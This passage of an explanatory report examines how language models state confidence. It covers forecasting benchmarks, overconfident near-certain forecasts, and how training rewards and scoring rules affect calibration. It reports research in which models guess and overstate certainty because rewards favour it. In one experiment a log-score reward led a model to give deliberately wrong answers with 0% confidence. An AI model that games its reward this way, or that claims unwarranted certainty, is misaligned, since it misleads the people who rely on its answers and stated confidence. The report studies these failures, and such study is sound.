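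Calibration alone still wouldn't show whether a model can revise its credence in response to evidence. To test that, the researchers would have to give it evidence between one answer and the next. For example, they could tell it that a strong solver had searched for both a proof and a counterexample and found neither. With the figures in the first column of the table above, this report should raise a credence of 70% to about 90%. With those in the second column, it should raise a credence of 50% only to about 56%. A model given the solver's record on other conjectures could estimate how far to move. Its credence should also fall sharply if the solver reports a counterexample that has passed a first check but not a full one. If the model answers 99.99% before and after both reports, its confidence is dogmatic, even if the conjecture turns out to be true.

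## Language models' record on forecasts and unknown quantities

Forecasts of world events can be checked much sooner than judgements about conjectures. An election or a central bank's decision can settle a question within weeks, and researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of model forecasts with known outcomes. By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate on average as expert human forecasters. There is less evidence on how often models are wrong when they claim to be nearly certain, and it is less favourable to them.

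### Keeping the answers out

A forecasting test measures memory instead if the outcomes are in the model's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, asks only about outcomes that nobody knows yet, which rules out this contamination, as Epoch AI points out. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, instead used past questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events. He kept only those that closed after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff he assumed for any of the models. All 300 questions in his sample resolved within 46 days.

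Tests on past events are more likely to be spoiled if the model can search the web, because the results may include articles written after the event. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know something.

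### Models against expert forecasters

Metaculus runs a regular tournament for AI bots. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, does the same for the ten best bots, and compares the two.

The score is 100 times the difference between the teams' log scores. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead for the professionals means they typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more.

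| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) published the last of these scores on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete together, and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

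Models have also gained on human forecasters on ForecastBench. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*, expert forecasters beat the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still had superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, ahead by 0.017 on the Brier score, and projected parity for November 2026. Parity seems to have come early. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

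Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats.

The benchmark also gives forecasters a strong hint on half of its questions. These come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that repeating this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. In August, Cassi's system had 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than repeating the price would.

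Dominus also ran a statistical test on 527 entries. It found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better. The test seems slightly harsh because the benchmark's scores use the market price on the due date, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompt.

The institute ran its own baseline models on the test with and without the market price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50% on every question, and 68.1 with it. These models weren't dogmatic in the strict sense, since new information moved their probabilities a long way. But copying the price would have scored even higher, so some of their adjustments to it made their forecasts worse. A model might also get credit for sensible extreme forecasts that it didn't work out itself. Half of the market questions had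 a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so a model that stays near the price will make many extreme forecasts, and most of them will be right.

### When near-certain forecasts fail

Nel's study tests extreme forecasts more directly. Five models were given questions, the rules for settling them, and an instruction to be calibrated. For each question, they gave a yes-or-no answer and a probability. Depending on the model, between 15% and 32% of the answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong. A calibrated forecaster would have been wrong on less than 10% of such answers.

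Some of the paper's other figures look even worse but are probably wrong. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% for only one of 300 questions, although only 40% of the events happened and about 65% of its answers were right. It seems to have reported confidence in its own answer instead, so the analysis counted "no, 95% sure" as a 95% chance of yes. That would greatly inflate its reported calibration error of 0.395, which is Nel's main evidence that extended reasoning harms calibration. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident on a simpler comparison, with average confidence about 15 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

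Claude appears to have understood the instruction, so its figures are easier to interpret.

| Claude's probability of "yes" | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 36 | 5.4% | 19% |
| 90% or more | 20 | 94.6% | 70% |

By Claude's own estimates, about 3 of these 56 forecasts should have failed. In fact 13 did.

Claude's overall Brier score gives little hint of this. It was 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 that comes from giving every event the same 40% chance. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, uses a standard formula that separates calibration from the rest of the score:

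Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each band and the share of events in that band that happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much that share differs between bands, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of them that happened. Claude's score, calculated from Nel's published bands, is about 0.020 − 0.034 + 0.241 = 0.227. The 56 extreme forecasts, including those that were wrong, account for only about 0.006 of that.

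The log score penalizes the same failures much more heavily. As an approximation, suppose Claude was 94.6% confident in each of the 56 extreme forecasts. Their average Brier score is then 0.21, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but their average log score is 0.72, worse than the 0.69 for answering 50%.

Human experts have made similar mistakes. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Tetlock then collected experts' political forecasts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Nate Silver's summary in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 15% of the events that the experts said had no chance of happening did happen, and about 25% of those they called sure things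 did not. Claude's failure rates of 19% and 30% are a little higher, but its forecasts were also less extreme, averaging about 5% and 95% rather than 0% and 100%. Claude also had to forecast October and November from training data that ended in April, apparently with no news to read. This excuses its lack of knowledge, but it should also have made Claude less confident.

Stronger results come from Prophet Arena, another benchmark built on prediction markets. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%, and the models made such forecasts often. The worst-calibrated model did about as well as o3 in the middle of the range but much worse at the extremes. Failure rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because near-certainty is easy to justify for some questions and not for others. The usual probability bands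 are also too wide to detect the most serious dogmatism. Forecasts of 91% and 99.99% fall into the same band, though the first should fail 900 times as often.

Bot builders have learned to be careful with extreme forecasts. A bot that gives 99.9% to an event that doesn't happen, when its rivals gave it 50%, loses about 620 points on Metaculus's scale. The bot that won in spring 2026 averaged 19 points a question, so it would need about 33 ordinary questions to make up that loss. If the event had happened, a forecast of 99.9% would have scored less than one point more than a forecast of 99%.

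*AI forecasting in 2026* describes one common cause of disastrous forecasts. Builders repeatedly report that a bot mistook an open question for a resolved one and submitted a near-certain forecast. Checking that the question is still open would prevent this mistake.

Many builders also cap their bots' forecasts at some minimum and maximum. In a survey of the fall 2025 tournament, 47% of the top 15 prizewinners did this, compared with 29% of the bottom half of the winners, though a survey can't establish that capping caused the better scores. A cap is a crude version of Cromwell's rule that limits the damage from a mistaken certainty without correcting the mistake.

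### Estimates of unknown quantities

The answer to many empirical questions is a number, so a model can also be overconfident by giving too narrow a range. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 178 quantities from datasets on jobs, company finance and health. Most of the quantities combined randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. The answer is in the dataset but has probably never appeared in print. Models had to give a probability distribution for each quantity, such as a normal curve with a mean and a standard deviation.

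The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates made from five random data points. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-point sample did for 74% of the health quantities, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of those about jobs.

The models' ranges were often too narrow. A calibrated normal curve has 80% of true values within about 1.3 standard deviations of its centre. On company finance, even the best models needed three standard deviations to cover 80%, so about a fifth of the true values lay further out, where a normal curve puts only 0.3% of its probability. Such curves satisfy Lindley's rule for continuous quantities, but they came close to excluding many of the right answers.

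A narrower distribution wasn't a reliable sign of a better estimate. Confidence tracked accuracy fairly well for the health questions but not consistently for the others, and changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

These distributions still contained useful information, and evidence could correct them. When Renda and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine o4-mini's distributions with five real data points, the resulting estimates were better than those from the five points alone about 70% of the time in all three fields. With 30 data points, the advantage on health disappeared. But the researchers did the updating, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would revise its own estimate by the right amount.

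Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, examined how confidence changes with difficulty. They gave 11 models, none of them recent, six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. In one set, LifeEval, each question gives a person's sex and a minimum age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. For a one-year margin, the models' confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. For a 20-year margin, their confidence averaged 80%, while the true probability was 92%.

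Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It can arise without vanity or stubbornness. If stated confidence is a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, where their confidence averaged 53.5% against an average true probability of 54.2%. The other models' confidence averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. However, three of the five reasoning models often seemed to recall the life tables, so memory may explain part of their advantage.

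A set of 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions provides a better test of extreme confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.4% confidence, which implies about 16 errors, but it made about 378. All five reasoning models answered between 83% and 86% of the questions correctly, so some questions may have been ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Such flaws wouldn't justify Gemini's confidence, because o3 was about as accurate and averaged only 83% confidence.

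Some false certainty may come from rounding. The non-reasoning models gave 91% of their LifeEval confidences as multiples of 5%. A model that always does this cannot express 99% confidence, only 95% or 100%.

More capable models don't necessarily handle the tails of a distribution better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examines forecasts of quantities that can grow suddenly, as in an epidemic. More capable models detected growth more precisely but also committed to it more strongly, raising the level they gave only a 10% chance of being exceeded. This improved their forecasts when the outcome was very high but worsened them in the more common case where it stayed near the middle. The more capable models therefore scored better when forecasts were judged only on whether the outcome passed one conventional threshold, but worse when the whole distribution was scored.

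A badly chosen target can also penalize confidence that is fully justified. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, drew 2,256 yes-or-no, date and quantity questions from Metaculus. They tested small, old models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and found calibration poor and inconsistently related to accuracy. But they scored confidence against a target calculated from the human crowd's forecast. For a yes-or-no question on which the crowd gave the correct answer a probability P, the target is:

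1/(1 + e^(−(1 + log₂ P)))

The target is one half when P is one half, but only 0.73 when P is 1. A model that gave 99% to something practically certain, and was right, would be penalized for not saying 73%. Yuan and colleagues argue, in line with Cromwell's rule, that absolute certainty about the future is undesirable even when it turns out to be correct, but their target discourages far more than absolute certainty.

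### From forecasts to unsettled science and conjectures

Predicting the result of an experiment is closer to judging a conjecture, because the answer may depend on a mechanism that nobody yet understands. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested whether models and neuroscientists could tell a study's real abstract from a version with an altered result. The models picked the real version about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%. The models were also right more often when they were more confident. This is good evidence that models can anticipate findings, but because one of the two versions was always correct, the test can't show whether a model treats a disputed finding as settled.

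Alexander (2026) accepts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and says that researchers now need to learn how this success decays on less traditional ones. Conjectures differ from traditional forecasting questions in several important ways.

A forecasting question normally has a deadline and gets an answer whether or not the event happens, so forecasters can learn from a fairly complete record of their errors. Metaculus found that adjusting bots' probabilities with a formula fitted to earlier results improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. A similar formula for conjectures would have to be fitted to those already settled, which are a biased sample.

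Some forecasting rules of thumb also don't apply to open mathematical questions. Metaculus's standard bot prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This helps in predicting whether anyone will resolve P versus NP by 2030, but not in judging whether P equals NP.

A model whose extreme forecasts often fail gives reason to distrust its extreme credences about mathematics. If it is wrong a quarter of the time when it claims 95% confidence about world events, it would be optimistic to take its 99.99% on a conjecture at face value. A good forecasting record is weaker evidence that its mathematical credences are reliable, because the best forecasting systems rely on fresh news, base rates and sometimes other people's forecasts, and an obscure conjecture may have none of these. Without the market price, the baseline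 models on ForecastBench did little better than a constant 50%, and most conjectures have never had a market price.

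## How training rewards shape stated confidence

Developers train a language model in stages that reward different things. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. The penalty for a wrong prediction grows without limit as the model becomes more certain of it, but this applies only to certainty about the next word, not to certainty about whether a claim is true. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward in reinforcement learning doesn't penalize false certainty.

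### Pretraining and the next word

At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Its loss is the log score of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so giving that token a probability of zero would cost infinitely much. The model can't do that anyway, because it turns its internal scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

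P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary. An exponential is never zero, so apart from rounding error, no token gets probability 0 or 1. Every language model's next-token probabilities therefore satisfy Cromwell's rule.

A language model can be dogmatic about claims even when it predicts text accurately. Suppose that in 97 of every 100 passages that give a verdict on some conjecture, the writer calls it true. After the opening words of such a passage, a perfectly trained model gives "true" a probability of about 97%. This is an accurate forecast of what people write, even if the conjecture is false or 96 of the writers copied the first. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but it doesn't stop a model from writing "100%". A model with an 80% chance of writing that will usually do so, and the reader won't see the other 20%.

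When most of the text is correct, though, pretraining does produce a useful kind of calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model gives its high-probability statements more total probability than they have in the training text, scaling those probabilities down slightly, and the rest up, would lower the loss. A model that has reached a minimum of the loss, and is flexible enough to make this adjustment, therefore has no such excess. The paper also shows that a calibrated model must make some errors, even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

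*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, was an early study of this kind of self-knowledge. They had a model answer a question and then judge its own answer "true" or "false", and took the probability of the token "true" as its confidence. The following year, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after post-training. Its plots for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so.

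Later work extends the base-model result to free-text answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures how often a model's repeated answers to a question agree in meaning, and whether that rate matches how often they are right. The two rates matched for nearly all the base models tested, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, as long as the models answered immediately. Post-training could make models overconfident on this measure, while letting a base model reason before answering mathematical questions made it underconfident.

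### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a credence of q in its best answer and states a confidence of c. Its expected reward is:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

When training gives a reward for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. A model that honestly reports 60% confidence in an answer gets the same reward as if it had reported 100%. "I don't know" also gets 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever the guess has any chance of being correct.

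The same reward also destroys the calibration a model gained in pretraining. Suppose a base model has a credence of 60% in one answer and 40% in another, and gives each answer that often. It is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gave the first answer, it would be right 60% of the time, so training pushes it to do that. It then gives the same answer every time, which looks like certainty, although its evidence hasn't changed. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts overconfidence in models that choose from a list of options, because the 1-or-0 reward measures accuracy and isn't a proper score.

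This derivation explains why models guess, but not why they so often state a confidence close to 100%, since the reward does not depend on the confidence stated. Training on human preferences may be part of the reason. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that the reward models used in this training, which predict what people will like, give higher scores to answers that express high confidence.

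### What happens to stated confidence in practice

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then asked the model for answers and its confidence in them, on similar questions and on six other datasets.

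| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained with the 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Trained with a Brier term added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scores in the second row are almost exactly what a model would get by answering "100%" to everything. Such a model's calibration error equals its error rate, and its AUROC is 0.50. Here the error rate was 37% on similar questions and 46% on the others, and the AUROC was 0.50 on both. On one of the other datasets, which contained easy common-sense questions, the model looked well calibrated only because about 90% of its answers were right.

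These figures don't show that reinforcement learning created the overconfidence. The base model's stated confidence was already poor, even though base models tend to be calibrated in how often they give each answer. On similar questions, the calibration error fell because accuracy rose, though stated confidence stayed too high. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, the 1-or-0 reward left one model's calibration error on other datasets at 0.48 and raised the other's only from 0.28 to 0.29. This reward may fail to correct overconfidence, and sometimes add to it, rather than create it.

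*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) did find that the average confidence of Qwen3-8B rose steadily during training with a correctness reward, and that its calibration error on a set of competition problems went from 0.312 to 0.362. The increase in error is modest, and the model was already poorly calibrated at the start. The effect on guessing seems clearer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often collapse after such training and that models attempt far more questions, as the derivation predicts.

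*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. However, Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Post-training can therefore make one measure of confidence less calibrated while leaving a better one available, so anyone claiming that it "hurts calibration" needs to specify which they measured.

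### Penalties that make "I don't know" worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues argue that false certainty persists because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They compare this to an exam on which students lose nothing by guessing. Under such scoring, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

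Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). With credence q, the expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with 95% credence has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, so it should answer. At 90% credence the expected score is 0, and at 80% it is −1.

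Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than 10% of a model's answers were wrong, although its instructions were to answer only if it was over 90% sure. Newer models have replaced all four, but the test is easy to repeat.

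As a simple remedy, the researchers also tried having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking at accuracy would reject it. When the penalties were stated, it improved the scores of all four models.

A single threshold shows only whether a model's credence is above or below it. At t = 0.9, a model that is 91% sure and one that is certain both answer and get the same score. To separate 99% from 99.99%, the threshold would have to lie between them, for example at t = 0.999, where the penalty for each mistake would be 999 points. The method is therefore good at discouraging bluffs but needs very large penalties to detect dogmatism.

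### Adding a proper score to the reward

The alternative is to have the model state its confidence as a number and reward it with a proper scoring rule, so that reporting its actual confidence earns the highest expected reward, whatever that confidence is. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score. They had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Training changed only how the model chose its confidence, so it could not raise its reward by changing the answer.

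On new trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations was about as well calibrated, at 0.019, but was worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The gains transferred unevenly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, it didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), though the ranking of answers did.

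Damani and colleagues wanted one training run to improve both the answers and the confidence. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the model's answer has probability p of being right and it reports p honestly, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When the researchers tried the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero.

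Training with both terms made calibration on similar questions nearly perfect, with almost no loss of accuracy, as the last row of the earlier table shows. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty helped far less, lowering its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. On other datasets, the model trained with both terms still had an error of 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training but too high to rely on its stated probabilities. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to one question. A model trained with both terms on mathematics instead had a calibration error of 0.25 on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 0.49 for the 1-or-0 reward.

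All these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so they are better evidence about the rewards than about today's leading systems. They also required questions with known answers, which open conjectures don't have.

Researchers have since varied the design. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses confidence that the model expresses while reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with the relative probability of two special tokens, which training can adjust directly. Because softmax gives both tokens a nonzero probability, the model's confidence can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but never reach either.

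*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model so that agreement among its answers, rather than a stated confidence, is a sign of correctness. It rewards correct answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. This works if there are many ways to be wrong. It seems badly suited to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conjecture is true, because there is only one wrong answer and all the mistaken attempts will agree.

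### Brier and log rewards near certainty

Suppose a model's credence in a claim is 99%, but it reports 100%. Under the Brier score, reporting x when the credence is q adds (x − q)² to the expected penalty, so rounding up adds 0.0001. Reporting 50% when the credence is 60% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much, though few people would call that the worse mistake. Under the log score, reporting 100% makes the expected penalty infinite.

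| Report, when the honest credence is 99% | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, log | Expected cost, log clipped at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.00008 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| 100% | 0.0001 | infinite | 0.014 |

Reinforcement learning has to detect the penalty for overstated confidence from individual outcomes. Under the Brier score, a model that says 100% instead of an honest 99% scores very slightly better in 99 cases out of 100 and about 0.02 worse in the remaining case. A difference that small is easily lost among the much larger differences between right and wrong answers. So although the Brier score is strictly proper, it gives a model little practical reason to distinguish near-certainty from certainty.

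A result by Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, helps explain where this weakness comes from. They take Kalai and colleagues' test, with its penalty of t/(1 − t), and average it over all thresholds, counting a model as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. Any such average, with any weights, makes honesty optimal and never rewards deliberate mistakes. Damani and colleagues' reward turns out to be the average that gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). The thresholds above 99% then get a combined weight of only 0.0001, so what happens there hardly matters. Giving every threshold equal weight raises their share to 1%, and produces this reward for a stated confidence c:

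- c for a correct answer
- c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong answer

The second line falls without limit as c approaches 1, so it penalizes false certainty as heavily as the log score does. Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid.

Trainers may still have good reason to prefer a bounded reward, partly because the checker may be wrong. If it marks a correct answer as false, a log reward imposes an unlimited penalty on fully justified confidence, and one such case can outweigh thousands of others. Damani and colleagues found that checker errors could destabilize training on mathematics, so they used only problems with numerical answers to avoid them.

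Adding a log score to the correctness reward can also bring back deliberate mistakes. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and it reports 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, which is better than the honest answer's expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues showed this with a game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. With the log reward, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

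The same log reward caused no such collapse on their paragraph questions, but Tan and colleagues saw one with a smaller model on a version of those questions. Accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on the easy questions, from 21% to 2% on the hard ones, and to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems.

A reward can penalize false certainty without limit and still avoid this. The hybrid never makes a deliberate mistake worthwhile, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 and an honest attempt always has a positive expected reward. In most of Tan and colleagues' tests, it left accuracy close to that of ordinary training. But on the mathematics set where the log reward failed completely, accuracy on easy problems was 33%, against 53% for the correctness reward and 51% for Damani and colleagues' reward. A log score with less than a fifth of the weight kept accuracy at 53%. The evidence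 so far suggests that strong penalties near certainty are feasible but can make training less reliable.

Logarithmic rewards are usually clipped to keep the penalty for a confident error finite. Bani-Harouni and colleagues treat any confidence below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%, so the largest penalty is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. All confidences from 99.9% to 100% then get the same reward, so the model has no reason to distinguish them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues consider this effect minor, which is reasonable for trivia but not for a conjecture, because later evidence can lower a confidence of 99.9% but not one of 100%.

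The 0-to-10 scale makes the blind spot larger. Its top two choices are 9, which counts as 90%, and 10, which is clipped to 99.9%. Choosing 10 instead of 9 gains about 0.104 if the answer is right and loses about 4.6 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward whenever the credence is above about 97.8%. The instructions define 10 as certainty, so a model that maximized expected reward would claim to be certain of answers that had a 2% chance of being wrong.

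A finer scale and a lower clipping point would reduce the problem. Clipping at one in a million instead of one in a thousand only doubles the largest penalty, to 13.8. But the model could learn to use the extra range only from evidence of how often its most confident answers fail, and failures that rare would hardly ever occur in training.

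## Training on questions that have no known answer

A calibration reward compares a stated probability with an outcome, so it can't be computed for a question that is still open. Developers can instead train a model on similar questions that have since been settled, where its answers can be checked. They can also reward it for giving answers that are consistent with each other, combine several models, or write down how it should discuss open questions, but none of these involves checking whether the model was right.

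### Events after the training data end

A language model hasn't read about events after its training data end, so a developer can ask it to predict ones that have already happened and score the answers immediately. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and 100,000 more written by software. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and stated a probability, and its reward was minus the Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the model's answers to each gave a Brier score of 0.190, which was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 but much worse than the market price's 0.151.

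Two similar experiments followed in 2026. *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, trained Qwen3-32B with the log score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, by Turtel, Wilczewski, Philip Tetlock and others, compared five proper scoring rules as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Experiment | Training questions | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
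|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 110,000 | 0.215, 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus questions | 5,120 | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, log reward | 7,076 | 0.186, 0.165 | 0.110, 0.043 |

Each row uses different test questions, so only the changes within a row are informative. In the last experiment, the Brier reward gave almost the same accuracy as the log reward but a higher calibration error (0.057). This is weak evidence for preferring the log reward, because the main comparison used a single training run per reward.

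Training on outcomes can also produce dogmatism. In one version of the 2025 experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The model gave probability 0 to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but clearly possible. The Brier score is strictly proper, so the problem came from how the training method used it. The method draws several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

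Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model tries the answers 90% and 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, 100% scores worse by 0.19, so 90% is the better answer on average. But dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes both gaps the same size. The 100% answer then gains nine times as often as it loses, by the same amount each time, and training pushes the model towards certainty. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the extreme bands.

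Repeated training on the same outcomes is another risk. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that enough passes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early. Both 2026 experiments clipped probabilities at 0.1% and 99.9%, so their results can't distinguish between forecasts beyond those limits.

Some of the calibration a model learns by predicting world events carries over to other subjects. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned news articles into about 52,000 questions with short written answers, such as the name of a new prime minister. After training on them, an 8-billion-parameter model was also better calibrated on a factual quiz and two sets of exam questions. The quiz and exam questions all had known answers, so this is only indirect evidence about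 calibration on conjectures.

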